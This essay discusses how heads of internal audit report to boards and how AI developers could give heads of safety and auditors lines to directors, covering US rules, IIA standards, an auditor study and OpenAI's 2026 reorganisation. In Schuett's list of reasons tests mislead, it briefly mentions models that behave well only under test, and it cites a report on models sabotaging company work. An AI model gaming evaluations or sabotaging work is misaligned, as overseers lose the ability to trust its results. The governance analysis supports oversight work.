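# Reporting to the Board and to Management: Internal Audit's Arrangement as a Model for Heads of AI Safety

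## Why heads of internal audit report to the board

Internal audit is a team inside a company that checks whether the company's risk management, controls and governance work, and reports what it finds to the board of directors. Its staff might test whether two people actually approve every large payment, whether former employees still have working passwords, or whether a factory's safety inspections happened on the dates in the log. Internal auditors are employees, whereas the external auditor is an outside accounting firm that gives an opinion on the company's financial statements. The head of internal audit is called the chief audit executive, even if their job title is different.

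A chief audit executive usually reports to both the audit committee and another executive. The audit committee, a group of independent directors that oversees financial reporting and the external auditor, also oversees the substance of internal audit's work. The other executive, often the chief executive or chief financial officer, handles day-to-day administration. From time to time, the chief audit executive also meets the directors without other executives present.

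People who design governance for AI developers have reason to study this arrangement, because auditors have dealt with a similar problem for decades. A head of safety is the most senior person at such a company whose main job is to limit harm from its models. That person may have to tell the board that a release the chief executive wants is too dangerous. If the chief executive controls the head of safety's budget, pay and access to directors, the board may never hear the warning.

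### The board's information problem

Most directors of a large company have other jobs. They meet a handful of times a year, read papers that executives wrote, and listen to presentations on subjects that executives largely chose. Yet one of the board's main tasks is to judge those executives. It decides whether to keep the chief executive and how much to pay them, and it assesses whether the company is taking on more risk than it can bear. Directors therefore depend on executives for evidence about the executives' own work.

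Managers can leave a board misinformed without lying, and each can have a decent reason for softening what they report. A division head might leave a problem out of the slides because they expect to fix it by next quarter. The finance chief, short of time, might then cut the section on controls to half a page. By the time the papers reach the board, a serious weakness may have become a line about "ongoing improvements".

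Independent directors solve only part of the problem, because they are free to ask management awkward questions but may not know which ones to ask. External auditors supply some outside evidence, but mostly about the accounts. A chemical company's board cannot learn from an audit of the balance sheet whether the plant's alarms work.

Internal auditors can find out what is happening inside a company because they work there all year, know the systems, and can pull records and talk to the staff who keep them. But they are also employees. An auditor who discovers that the finance department has been hiding costs, as WorldCom's internal auditors did in 2002, is in a poor position to report it if the finance chief decides on their promotion.

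Independence is the auditors' term for protection against this, and they distinguish it from objectivity. The definitions the profession used until its latest revision, reproduced in *Standards Update Mapping new to old*, describe independence as freedom from conditions that threaten unbiased work and objectivity as an unbiased state of mind. A company can create independence by changing who hires and pays the auditor and who hears their findings, but these changes don't create objectivity, and a timid or careless auditor will still produce poor reports.

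### The two reporting lines and the private session

Functional reporting means answering to the board for the substance of the work: the mandate, the plan, the resources, the findings, and the chief audit executive's own appointment and removal. Suppose the chief audit executive plans to examine how the sales department records its contracts. If the audit committee approves the plan, the head of sales cannot remove that audit, even if he or she objects to it.

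Administrative reporting means answering to an executive for day-to-day matters. The chief executive's office approves the auditor's travel expenses, provides the team's office space and arranges its payroll. Directors meet only a few times a year, so they are badly placed to do this.

In a private session, directors meet the head of a function with no other executives present. The chief executive and the finance chief leave at the end of an ordinary committee meeting, and the committee's chair asks the head of internal audit whether anyone has refused to hand over documents since the last meeting. It is easier to answer honestly when the person who refused is not in the room.

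Having both reporting lines is called dual reporting. A board-approved charter normally records it, along with the auditor's mandate and rights of access. The older professional text quoted above called for the chief audit executive to have "direct and unrestricted access to senior management and the board", and listed dual reporting as one way to achieve this. Access to management matters because an auditor whom the executives ignore learns late about new systems or planned acquisitions and has trouble getting problems fixed.

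The boundary between the reporting lines is less clear in practice than in the definitions. Approving expenses is an administrative matter, but an executive who questions every trip to a troubled subsidiary influences what the auditor sees. Boards therefore have to decide separately who holds each power, such as setting the auditor's pay.

### The Three Lines Model

Dual reporting is based on a view of how a company should divide up its internal checks. That view is usually stated as the Three Lines Model of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international standard-setting body. The IIA endorsed an earlier version, the "three lines of defense", in 2013 and revised and renamed it in 2020.

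When an organization pays suppliers, the first line is the purchasing department, which orders goods, approves invoices and owns the risk that an invoice is fake. The second line is a compliance or risk team, which sets the approval limits, watches for odd patterns and challenges the buyers when it finds one. The third line is internal audit, which takes a sample of payments and tests whether the buyers followed the limits and whether the compliance team's limits and monitoring were adequate.

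In this scheme, purchasing and compliance are part of management, and internal audit is not. The compliance team may be highly skilled and willing to argue, but it helped design the controls and advises on them every week, so it would be evaluating its own work if it told the board whether they were effective. Internal audit neither runs the purchasing nor designs the limits, so it can give the board an independent, evidence-based statement about whether the controls work, which the profession calls assurance.

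The Three Lines Model is a way of thinking about roles and has no legal force. When the IIA circulated a draft update in early 2026, the Society for Corporate Governance, whose members advise company boards, supported a principles-based, adaptable framework and urged the IIA to avoid language that companies could read as prescriptive (Morrison, 2026, *Society Submits Comment Letter on Draft Update to the Three Lines Model*). Some companies depart from the model, for instance by putting one executive in charge of both risk management and internal audit. A board that allows this needs another way to get an independent review of the risk team.

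### What the rules require, and of whom

In the United States, the arrangement draws on a statute, stock exchange rules and the profession's own standards. Some are much more binding than others, and the reporting line to the board comes only from the professional standards.

| Part of the arrangement | Where it comes from | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|---|
| An independent audit committee that hires and oversees the external auditor | Law: the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, carried out through regulator and exchange rules | Companies listed on a US exchange |
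| An internal audit function | Listing rule of the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) | NYSE companies, after a grace period; Nasdaq has no such rule |
| Separate meetings between the audit committee and internal auditors | NYSE listing rule | NYSE companies |
| Functional reporting to the board | Professional standards of the IIA | Auditors who follow the standards; boards only if they agree |
| Administrative reporting to an executive | Professional custom | Nobody, unless the company's own charter provides for it |

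The table describes an ordinary listed company, and bank supervisors expect more of banks. The first three rows do not apply to a privately held AI developer. Its board could adopt all of the arrangement or none of it without breaking any securities law or listing rule.

### Sarbanes-Oxley and the audit committee

Congress passed the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 301 makes the audit committee directly responsible for appointing, paying and overseeing the external auditor. Every committee member must be independent. The committee must set up a procedure for complaints about accounting, including a confidential, anonymous channel for employees. It may also hire its own lawyers and advisers at the company's expense. Congress told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, to make the stock exchanges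 refuse to list any company that fails to comply.

The SEC's strict test of independence bars committee members from taking any consulting or advisory fee from the company, however small, according to FindLaw's *SEC Expected to Approve Final NYSE Corporate Governance Listing Standards*, a legal advisory on the 2003 exchange rules. The ban covers fees paid to a member's spouse or to a law firm or investment bank in which the member is a partner. An executive officer of an affiliated company also cannot serve on the committee.

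Other parts of the Act put duties on executives. Section 302 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to certify the company's financial reports. Section 404 requires management to assess the controls over financial reporting, and at some companies the external auditor must then attest to that assessment.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act appears to contain nothing about the chief audit executive's reporting line. The IIA (2026) complains that the law "does not formally define or recognize internal auditing". Section 201 lists internal audit among the services that an accounting firm may not sell to a company whose books it audits, but that rule protects the external auditor's independence. Section 301 gives the audit committee authority over the external auditor but not over the company's internal auditors. A company can therefore comply with Section 301 while its chief audit executive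 answers only to the chief financial officer.

### The exchanges

The NYSE goes further than Congress did by requiring every listed company to have an internal audit function, which gives management and the audit committee ongoing assessments of risk management and internal control (Listed Company Manual, Section 303A.07(c)). A company may outsource this work, but not to its external auditor. According to FindLaw's advisory, the audit committee's charter must also include helping the board oversee internal audit's performance, and the committee must meet separately with the internal auditors from time to time.

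Those provisions put the auditor in contact with the directors, but they do not establish functional reporting. They do not specify who appoints the chief audit executive, who can remove that person, or who approves the budget. Under the wording FindLaw summarises, a finance chief could choose the contractor that does the auditing, as long as the committee oversees the contractor's performance and meets with it separately.

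The NYSE's draft rules, published with its commentary in the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change and Amendment No. 1* (2003), let a company do without a majority of independent directors and without independent nominating and pay committees if one holder had more than half the votes. The company still had to follow the remaining rules, including those on the audit committee. In the commentary, the NYSE described that committee as the "crucial intersection" where executives, outside auditors, internal auditors and the full board meet.

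The NYSE gives newly listed companies a year to set up internal audit. At first, companies moving from another market had this grace period, but companies selling shares to the public for the first time did not. The exchange thought the difference anomalous and asked to give both a year (SEC, 2013). Davis Polk's *NYSE IPO Companies Gain a Transition Period to Meet Internal Audit Requirements* reports that the SEC approved the change on 22 August 2013.

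In the summer of 2026 the NYSE asked the SEC to lengthen the period for newly public companies from one year to five. *IPOs* (Dunshee, 2026) sets out the exchange's reasons. Newly public companies are already upgrading their accounting systems and hiring staff, and new directors need time to learn the business before they can help design a useful audit function. In the meantime, the exchange argued, investors could rely on the audit committee, the external auditor and the Sarbanes-Oxley certifications. The NYSE added that its internal audit requirement predates Sarbanes-Oxley, and that investors could now treat the requirement as a supplement to the statute.

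That last piece of history is doubtful. The NYSE began its reform process in June 2002, before the Act, but according to the SEC's 2003 notice, the exchange filed the proposed rules on 16 August 2002, about two weeks after the Act became law. The draft text also refers to the Act by name. The argument about substitutes has a more serious flaw, because the certifications and control assessments concern financial reporting, whereas the internal audit rule covers the company's risk management processes generally. For a company whose most serious risks lie in its products, five years of financial certifications would be a poor substitute.

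The proposal was unpopular with auditors. The SEC received more than 100 comment letters, and the vast majority raised concerns or opposed the change outright, according to CFO Brew's *Auditors oppose NYSE proposal to push back internal-audit timeline*. Many of the writers earn their living from internal audit, but some of their points stand regardless. Brad Schafer, an accounting professor at Kennesaw State University, pointed out that the NYSE had not identified how many companies found the one-year limit a burden or weighed the cost of going without internal audit. The Council of Institutional Investors objected that the SEC was itself proposing exemptions from the Sarbanes-Oxley requirements on which the NYSE relied. John Heagy, a senior manager at the accounting firm Cherry Bekaert, wrote one of the few supportive letters. He thought five years might be excessive but one year was fast,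 and said that internal audit had become a "check the box exercise". A company planning to list will need to check which period is in force on its listing date.

Nasdaq does not require an internal audit function, and the NYSE used that fact in its own favour. Cooley's *NYSE Proposes Extending Internal Audit Transition Period* notes that many of the larger Nasdaq companies have one anyway. The audit committee rules come from Congress, so they apply on both exchanges. An AI developer listed on Nasdaq would therefore need an independent audit committee, but would not have to give it an internal auditor to question.

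### The professional standards

The reporting line comes from the IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), which took effect on 9 January 2025. The IIA is a private association with more than 265,000 members, and it awards the profession's main certificate. Its president, Anthony Pugliese, called functional reporting to the board or its audit committee "a hallmark of the profession" in *Comments in Response to PCAOB Request for Public Comment on Strategic Priorities* (2026), a letter to the US body that oversees external auditors.

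Each standard starts with requirements, which are mandatory practices for internal auditors. It then gives considerations for implementation, which describe common and preferred ways of meeting the requirements, and examples of evidence that an auditor can use to show conformance. Only Domain III, which covers governing the internal audit function, also includes "essential conditions", which are tasks for the board and senior management.

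The separate label reflects the limits of the IIA's authority. The IIA can tell auditors what they must do because they have joined a profession and want to claim that they follow its rules, but it has no such authority over directors or chief executives. So it lists what auditors need from them and asks the chief audit executive to obtain it.

Standard 7.1, on organisational independence, requires the chief audit executive to confirm to the board at least once a year that the function is independent. It also sets out an essential condition, that the board should establish a direct reporting relationship with the chief audit executive. The IIA cannot overrule directors who would rather leave the auditor under the finance chief, but the chief audit executive has to explain to them, with examples, what the function could lose.

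Plante Moran (2024), an accounting firm that advises companies on the new text, tells directors to ask both senior management and the chief audit executive whether any restriction on scope, access, authority or resources is hindering internal audit's work. Asking both matters because a manager who imposed a restriction may well see it as ordinary budgeting.

A company that refuses an essential condition faces mild consequences. The standards call for an outside quality assessment at least every five years, and an assessor who finds that the head of internal audit has no real line to the board will probably report it. The company would then have to explain that finding if it wanted to say its internal audit conforms to the standards. External auditors also add pressure. Under AS 2605, a US auditing standard, they must judge how competent and objective internal auditors are before relying on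 their work, and heavier reliance can reduce duplicated testing. A private firm that has no interest in claiming conformance or reducing testing can ignore the standards without penalty.

### The 2026 call for reform

On 17 March 2026 the IIA asked Congress to close some of the gap between custom and law. It had formed a working group on Sarbanes-Oxley and taken comments from October to November 2025, as interest in amending the Act grew in Congress. The resulting paper makes five recommendations:

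- write definitions of "internal auditing" and the "internal audit function" into law, and recognise the profession's standards;
- re-examine how companies comply with Sections 302 and 404, with attention to internal audit's part in that work;
- improve coordination between internal and external auditors;
- look for ways to cut compliance costs, including through new technology;
- bring regulators and internal auditors into closer contact.

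The strongest argument for defining internal audit in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act is that internal auditors already do work the Act requires. In its letter to the audit regulator, the IIA cites a 2025 KPMG study in which most respondents spent more than 60% of their internal audit hours on Sarbanes-Oxley compliance. It is odd that the Act takes up so much of their time without defining what they do. The figure also suggests that retesting financial controls leaves auditors less time for other risks that the board may know little about, a problem the IIA discusses less.

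The IIA also has an interest in such a law, which would favour the standards it writes and the certificates it awards. None of its five recommendations, as the institute summarises them, would require a company's chief audit executive to report to the board. Recognising the standards in law might push companies that way, depending on how Congress worded it, but defining internal auditing in a statute would not by itself turn an essential condition into a legal duty of directors.

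## Choosing which post gets the line to the board

A private AI developer is free to copy internal audit's arrangement, but its board must first decide who should have the reporting line. The head of safety seems the natural choice, because that person probably knows more than any other executive about what the company's models can do and is likely to be the first to object to a release. But while auditors examine other people's work, a head of safety's staff often test for dangerous capabilities, build the filters that block dangerous answers and advise on whether a model is ready for release.

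If the head of safety tells the directors that a new model refuses almost every request for help with making a pathogen, the directors should take this seriously as an expert's opinion about the model. They have less reason to accept it as proof that the company's filters and tests are sound, because the head of safety's team made them. If the testers missed an easy way around the filter, the board would be relying on their own boss's account of their work.

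A board can respond in three ways. It can give the head of safety dual reporting and accept the conflict. It can leave the head of safety under the chief executive and have a separate auditor, who examines the safety work, report to the board. Or it can have both report to the board.

### What the standards let an auditor run

Auditors have rules for this conflict because companies often ask a chief audit executive to run something besides internal audit. The IIA lists typical reasons: a new regulation requires controls immediately, the chief audit executive has the right expertise, or the company is too small to afford a separate compliance team. A young AI developer could easily face any of these situations.

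The standards permit such duties on certain conditions. The chief audit executive must discuss with the board and senior management any role that could impair independence. If the role is permanent, the charter must record the duties and the safeguards, and the company must find another source of assurance for that area, such as an outside firm that reports independently to the board. If the role is temporary, an independent third party must provide the assurance while it lasts and for 12 months afterwards, and the chief audit executive must plan how to hand the duties to management. The IIA warns that 12 months may not always be long enough.

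One of the IIA's examples of impaired independence is a chief audit executive who supervises an audit of an area they are responsible for. In another, the chief audit executive reports administratively to a finance chief who also runs the treasury, which makes the audit of the treasury suspect. An AI developer would create the same problem by placing a small safety audit team under the head of safety.

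Under these rules, most heads of safety could not give their boards assurance on the subjects those boards care about most. A board could treat the head of safety's operational work as a permanent non-audit duty and hire outsiders to check it, but that exception would cover nearly the whole job.

### An experiment with 117 auditors

The rules assume that people who help to run a control are less willing to report its failure. Such overlap is common. In a 2005 survey, mostly of North American internal auditors, internal audit was primarily responsible for company-wide risk management at 36% of organisations. *Internal audit involvement in Enterprise Risk Management* (de Zwaan, Stewart and Subramaniam, 2009) tested in Australia whether involvement in risk management affects what an auditor reports. Of the 300 certified internal auditors who were sent questionnaires, 117 replied. They had worked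 in internal audit for an average of more than 12 years.

Each respondent read a story about Alpha Ltd, a fictional listed construction company. An internal audit staff member discovers a serious breakdown in the procedures for managing risk in contract specifications. The breakdown could hurt the performance assessments of the people involved, and the external auditors are unlikely to notice it because it is not financial. Company policy requires Tim, the chief internal auditor, to prepare a special report for the audit committee, but he could instead fix the procedures quietly.

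The respondents rated how likely Tim was to report the breakdown, from 1 (highly unlikely) to 9 (highly likely). The researchers asked about Tim rather than the respondents' own conduct because they expected more truthful answers to a sensitive question that way.

The researchers varied two features of the story to make four versions, and each respondent read only one. The first was Tim's role in risk management. In the heavy-involvement versions, he had championed the risk management programme, still ran most of its workshops and had told the risk officer which procedures to adopt, insisting on several cheaper ones. In the light-involvement versions, he evaluated and reported on the risk managers' work, but they and the general manager made the decisions.

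The second feature was the strength of the audit committee. The stronger committee had only independent members, met at least six times a year, spoke privately with Tim after its meetings and took an active part in appointing, dismissing and paying internal auditors. The weaker committee met twice a year, had never met privately with the auditors and tended to leave audit staffing and budgets to the general manager.

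| Average likelihood that Tim reports (1 to 9) | Heavy involvement | Light involvement | Both levels of involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger committee | 5.32 (22 people) | 7.11 (36 people) | 6.43 (58 people) |
| Weaker committee | 5.06 (32 people) | 7.30 (27 people) | 6.08 (59 people) |
| Both committees | 5.17 (54 people) | 7.19 (63 people) | |

Respondents gave Tim an average of 5.17 when he was heavily involved in risk management and 7.19 when he was lightly involved, a difference far too large to put down to chance. (One sentence in the paper attaches these two averages to the wrong groups, but its table of results and its conclusions agree with the figures here.)

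The committee's strength made no significant difference. The small gap between 6.43 and 6.08 overstates its effect, because more of the people who read about the stronger committee also happened to read about a lightly involved Tim. With the stronger committee, the average score was 0.26 points higher when Tim was heavily involved and 0.19 points lower when he was lightly involved.

This is a reason to doubt that a board line will remove the head of safety's conflict. The stronger committee held private sessions and had a say over the auditors' jobs and pay, both central features of dual reporting. Yet experienced auditors did not expect these to make Tim more willing to admit a failure in procedures he had helped to choose. They also doubted that either committee would discover the breakdown on its own, rating the likelihood at 3.83 for the stronger committee and 3.32 for the weaker one.

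The experiment is limited because it measured opinions about a fictional auditor, not what real auditors do. All the respondents held a professional certificate, so they may have had higher standards than other auditors. The researchers also changed the committee's quality and its closeness to Tim at the same time. They concede that a demanding committee might frighten an auditor who had made a mistake and so cancel out the benefit of a close relationship, although they think this unlikely.

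Tim's insistence on cheaper procedures also complicates the result, because some of the effect may come from personal blame rather than involvement. This hardly matters for a head of safety, since anyone who has approved a weak filter faces much the same blame.

More importantly, the researchers did not vary how hard the chief executive pressed Tim to keep quiet, and a board line exists mainly to counter that kind of pressure. A head of safety who opposes a release is challenging someone else's decision rather than admitting a mistake. The experiment therefore gives a board good reason to doubt what a head of safety reports about their own safeguards, but little reason to deny that person access to directors.

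### Risk and compliance officers with access to directors

Other people who run controls already have such access. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2023), the chief risk officer of a large US bank holding company oversees the company's risk management and monitors and tests its risk controls. The officer must report weaknesses and emerging risks to the board's risk committee and resolve the weaknesses promptly. An auditor who took on the duty of resolving weaknesses would lose independence over that area.

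The bank rule nonetheless requires the chief risk officer to "report directly to both the risk committee and chief executive officer". The company must also make sure that the officer's pay and other incentives are consistent with an objective assessment of its risks. These requirements are in a part of the Code of Federal Regulations (2023) for holding companies with at least $100 billion in assets. The Code of Federal Regulations (2017) required the risk committee to be independent, to have no other function and to review the chief risk officer's reports at least quarterly.

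A head of safety is more like a chief risk officer than a chief audit executive, because heads of safety and chief risk officers both work on the problems they report. But the bank rule, unlike internal audit's arrangement, does not split the two reporting lines into substance and administration. An AI developer that copied the bank rule would still have to decide whether the committee or the chief executive prevails when they disagree.

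For compliance officers, whose job is to keep the company within the law, the pressure comes from prosecutors. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* lists questions for prosecutors to consider when they assess a company's efforts to prevent misconduct. In the 2017 version, these included whether compliance staff had a direct reporting line to anyone on the board, how often they met the directors and whether senior managers were present. The 2024 version still includes reporting lines among the things to examine.

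JD Supra's *Unpacking the Justice Department’s Compliance Remediation Standards (Part I of II)* reports that Justice Department officials stressed they were not requiring compliance chiefs to report to the chief executive or a board committee on day-to-day matters. The article predicts that a compliance chief who reports to the board every quarter, with management absent for part of the meeting, would probably count as independent enough even if they worked under the company's top lawyer. This is one commentator's prediction, but it suggests that a company can give someone real access to directors without moving them out of management.

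It is harder to show that such lines make a company safer. *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer*, an article in the trade magazine Bank Director, uses JPMorgan Chase as its test case. The bank had both a board risk committee and a chief risk officer in 2012, yet it lost $6 billion that year through a flawed trading strategy at its London-based chief investment office. That office had its own chief risk officer and risk management structure. Jamie Dimon, the bank's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee that the office had misinformed senior management.

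JPMorgan's loss is not enough to establish Bank Director's conclusion that the two safeguards do not reduce risk, because nobody knows what the bank would have lost without them. Having both a committee and a risk officer also does not prove that the officer had a direct line to the committee. But Dimon's explanation points to a real weakness, which is that a senior risk officer can pass on only what they know. A head of safety who depends on each research team's account of its own tests could mislead the board without realising it.

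### Schuett's case for internal audit

Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, makes the main case for a separate auditor in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), which is about companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. He argues that a chief risk officer tells the board how much risk the company is running and what managers are doing about it, while a chief audit executive tells the board how far it can trust that account. At an AI developer, the head of safety might report that a model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack, and the auditor might then report that the testers spent only two days trying to make it do so.

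Schuett gives several reasons why tests of AI models might mislead a board:

- The company may never have tested for some dangerous capabilities.
- A model may behave differently in ordinary use than it does in a laboratory.
- Most tests record what a model does without explaining why, so a model that behaves well only under test could pass.
- The people who build a model often run the tests during its training, and they have reasons to play down a worrying result, perhaps without realising it.

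An auditor could review how the company chooses its tests, sit in on discussions of the results and challenge interpretations that look too convenient. Schuett also wants auditors to check whether the company follows its safety framework, the published policy on which capabilities trigger which tests, safeguards or pauses. Pausing is extremely expensive, so the people who apply the policy have strong incentives to conclude that the safeguards are good enough. An auditor who attends the meetings and interviews the staff has a chance of telling whether they take the policy seriously or only complete its formal steps.

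Schuett also suggests that an engineer who believes a model is dangerous, but whose manager threatens to fire them for saying so, could go to internal audit. The auditors could then take the case to the board, and sensitive details would stay inside the company. He acknowledges that auditors do not typically do this.

One drawback Schuett acknowledges is friction. Researchers and executives may find auditors annoying and bureaucratic, and audits can delay releases. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and revisions before it released GPT-4 in 2023. Schuett thinks an auditor would plausibly have found flaws in some of the methods, and that fixing them and repeating the assessment could have added weeks or months. He argues that such a delay might also be in a developer's own interest, and notes that Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after Google's Bard chatbot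 made mistakes in a public demonstration. That example doesn't help his case much, because a safety auditor wouldn't mainly be looking for a chatbot's factual mistakes.

Another drawback is capture. Senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors who are officially independent, for example by making it clear that helpful colleagues get interesting assignments. Schuett therefore recommends adding outside checks, such as external auditors and independent red teams, which attack a system to find its weaknesses. An auditor in a new post would still face the pressure that a head of safety would, but would at least have no safeguards of their own to defend.

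A shortage of skills may be the hardest problem for now, since few people understand both AI and auditing. Schuett also found no established method for auditing the safety of the most capable models. He suggests that developers train auditors in AI and AI governance specialists in auditing. Until they have, a board may have to choose between a head of safety who understands the tests but has a stake in them and an independent auditor who may not recognise a poor test.

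### Designing the audit function

Schuett leaves open how a developer would set up such a function in practice. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) address this in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, a paper for Arcadia Impact, a London organisation. They examine what the audits should cover, who should do them, how often, and what information the auditors should see. No developer tried these designs for the paper, so its ratings of cost and disruption are informed judgements.

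Auditors can examine the model itself, for instance by checking whether the tests for dangerous capabilities are valid. This gives the most direct evidence of danger, but it is expensive, and the findings go out of date quickly as people discover new ways around a model's safeguards. Auditors can also examine the systems around the model, such as access controls, monitoring and protection against theft. For this they can use established methods from computer security, and the findings stay current for longer.

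A third type of audit looks at governance, including who approves releases and how concerns reach the board. It is the cheapest and disrupts staff the least, but it can be falsely reassuring. Gomez and colleagues cite the credit-reporting company Equifax, which had documented risk registers and incident policies before its 2017 data breach. Its staff had still left known security flaws unpatched, and attackers exploited them. A safety auditor who looked only at committee charters and approval forms could miss the same kind of failure.

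Gomez and colleagues favour an in-house chief audit executive who can bring in outside specialists. Employees can work with highly sensitive material inside the company's existing security, and specialists supply missing skills and add credibility. Outsourcing the whole job is quicker, but it means sharing more secrets with people who know the company less well. The company can change its approach as it grows. Monzo, a British bank, began with a fully outsourced audit function in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

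The developer's own safety staff are the obvious hires for an in-house team, but they may then audit controls they recently helped design. Gomez and colleagues therefore call for a cooling-off period. The 12 months that the IIA requires after a chief audit executive's temporary duties would be a reasonable starting point. A longer gap may be necessary for someone who built a filter that is still in use.

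Internal auditors in most industries review high-risk areas about once a year. According to figures that Gomez and colleagues cite, AI developers release major models roughly every 110 days, so three releases could go by between annual audits. The paper suggests keeping the annual cycle for governance, reviewing the fastest-changing risks more often and monitoring some systems automatically. Auditors can also carry out a limited, unscheduled review in six to eight weeks, but that is still too slow for a disagreement about a release due in days.

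Finally, auditors need enough information to support their conclusions. They can learn what the company intends to do from its policies and organisation charts, and what staff actually do from interviews and incident records. Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are much more dangerous to share, because anyone who stole them could run the model without the developer's safeguards. Developers can reduce the danger with secure rooms, monitored sessions and time limits. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had restricted access of this kind to the internal reasoning of two OpenAI models.

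Without such access, an auditor should offer only limited assurance and say what they could not check. METR, another outside evaluator, reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. METR relied mainly on Anthropic's answers to detailed questions about its assumptions and did not inspect most of the sensitive evidence. This kind of review can expose weak reasoning, but the board still has to take the company's word for many of the facts.

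### How the European code divides the work

The European Union already separates running safety work from vouching for it. Commitment 8 in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, concerns "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks from the most capable models. Companies that sign the Code agree to define who is responsible for four kinds of work. They can presume they have met this part of the commitment if they divide the work as follows, to the extent appropriate for their models' risks.

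| Responsibility | The work | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Overseeing how the company assesses and reduces the risks | A board committee or another suitable independent body |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and responding to serious incidents | Executives who run activities such as research or product development |
| Support and monitoring | Supporting and monitoring that process, including conducting risk assessments | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research or product development |
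| Assurance | Telling the board or another independent body whether the process is adequate | A chief audit executive, head of internal audit or suitable subcommittee, supported by internal audit and outside reviewers |

A head of safety who assesses risks and advises on releases belongs in the support and monitoring row. If they also ran the research that produces new models, they would break the rule separating that job from the company's core business. The wording is less clear about someone who leads research on making models safer but has no control over training new ones. In either case, a different party is presumed to provide assurance.

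Commitment 8 allows the head of safety to report to the board but does not require it. Signatories must make sure their top management bodies oversee the resources for each responsibility, including computing power. This matters to an auditor because repeating a test on a large model takes a substantial share of the company's chips.

The commitment is more flexible than it appears in the table. Its general wording mentions internal assurance providers only "if available", and smaller companies can have their board review the safety process periodically instead of appointing an auditor. The European Commission describes the Code as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that companies may demonstrate compliance in other ways, and that enforcement of the Act's rules for general-purpose models starts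 on 2 August 2026. A developer could therefore divide the work differently, but it would have to persuade regulators that its alternative was adequate.

### Matching the line to the job

The three options protect a board against different failures.

| Who has a line to the board | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Head of safety only | Directors hear early warnings from the person closest to the models | They get no independent view of the safeguards |
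| Separate auditor only | Directors get independent evidence about the tests and safeguards | The head of safety's urgent objections may reach them only through the chief executive |
| Both | Directors hear warnings and can check how far to trust the safety team's methods | Staff answer more questions, directors read more reports and the company pays for two functions |

A large developer should give both the head of safety and the auditor a line to the board, because neither can do the other's job. An auditor who needs six weeks for a quick review cannot replace a head of safety who sees a problem three days before a release. The experiment by de Zwaan and colleagues suggests that private sessions alone are unlikely to make a head of safety candid about their own team's failures.

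The head of safety and the auditor can have different lines to the board. The head of safety could report directly to both the chief executive and a board committee, in a version of the bank risk officer's arrangement, with pay that does not reward approving releases. The auditor needs full functional reporting to the board and should report administratively to the chief executive, not to the head of safety or the head of research. The head of safety's charter should also make clear that their reports do not count as assurance on safeguards their own team built.

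Having both risks overloading the board. Schuett warns that boards can suffer from "assurance fatigue" when several functions report separately, and he suggests common terms, shared risk thresholds and, where appropriate, joint reports. Common terms would help directors compare what they hear. A joint report from the auditor and the head of safety is riskier, because the head of safety could soften the auditor's criticism before the board saw it.

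A small developer may not be able to afford an audit team or find anyone qualified to lead one. It can still give the head of safety a line to the board at almost no cost, and hire an outside specialist each year to examine the few safeguards whose failure would do the most harm. The directors should choose that specialist themselves and receive the findings at the same time as the head of safety.

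## Who safety leaders answer to now, and which directors could receive their reports

A head of safety's reports to the board need to reach directors who can act on them. At most companies, these could go to the audit committee, another committee or the full board. OpenAI and Anthropic have more options, because a nonprofit with its own board controls OpenAI, and an independent trust has the right to elect most of Anthropic's directors. Google DeepMind and xAI belong to larger groups, so the directors with real power are at the parent company. At Meta, one founder controls the shareholder vote.

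### OpenAI puts safety under research

In July 2026 Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told staff that he was leaving. He had held the post since 2024, and his work included testing models for dangerous capabilities (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). His departure followed a reorganisation that changed who the safety teams answer to.

Mark Chen, the chief research officer, announced the change in a memo that WIRED saw. He put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, who was already vice president of research and head of alignment (the work of getting models to do what their developers intend). She became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams before, became interim head of safety systems and reports to Glaese. Glaese reports to Chen, according to *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, a critical commentary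 on the merger.

The head of safety may have been closer to the top only months before. Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers*, a blog post relaying reporting by The Information, says that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, stopped overseeing safety and security directly so that he could concentrate on raising capital and building data centres. He gave safety to Chen and security to Greg Brockman, the company's president. If this second-hand account is right, two research executives were added between the head of safety and the chief executive in a short time.

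Chen gave speed as the reason, writing that the demands on safety kept increasing because OpenAI was training models much faster and "release cycles have come down greatly in turn". This is a serious argument, because safety staff who first see a model when it is nearly finished can do little except approve it or object. If they work alongside the researchers, they can spot a new capability during training and ask for changes while these are still easy to make. A shared boss can also move people and computing power to a safety problem without negotiating with another department.

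But a joint boss can also settle disagreements before anyone outside research hears of them. Suppose Jain wants two more weeks to test a model and the research teams want to start on the next one. Glaese is responsible for both, and her own manager's job is research. She may well decide fairly, but Altman and the directors might never learn of the dispute. The European Union's code of practice, by contrast, separates risk monitoring from research.

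*The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* argues that this structure matters more than the number of safety leaders who have left, which it puts at five or six in two years. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists three others who left that summer or in the months before it: Joshua Achiam, the former head of mission alignment; Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams; and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics. The list does not show that anyone pushed them out, but the departures still matter because directors have had little time to get to know the people who might one day need to warn them.

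An interim head is in a particularly awkward position because the superiors she might have to contradict in front of the board presumably have a large say in whether she gets the permanent job. OpenAI could reduce the pressure on her by having directors approve the permanent appointment.

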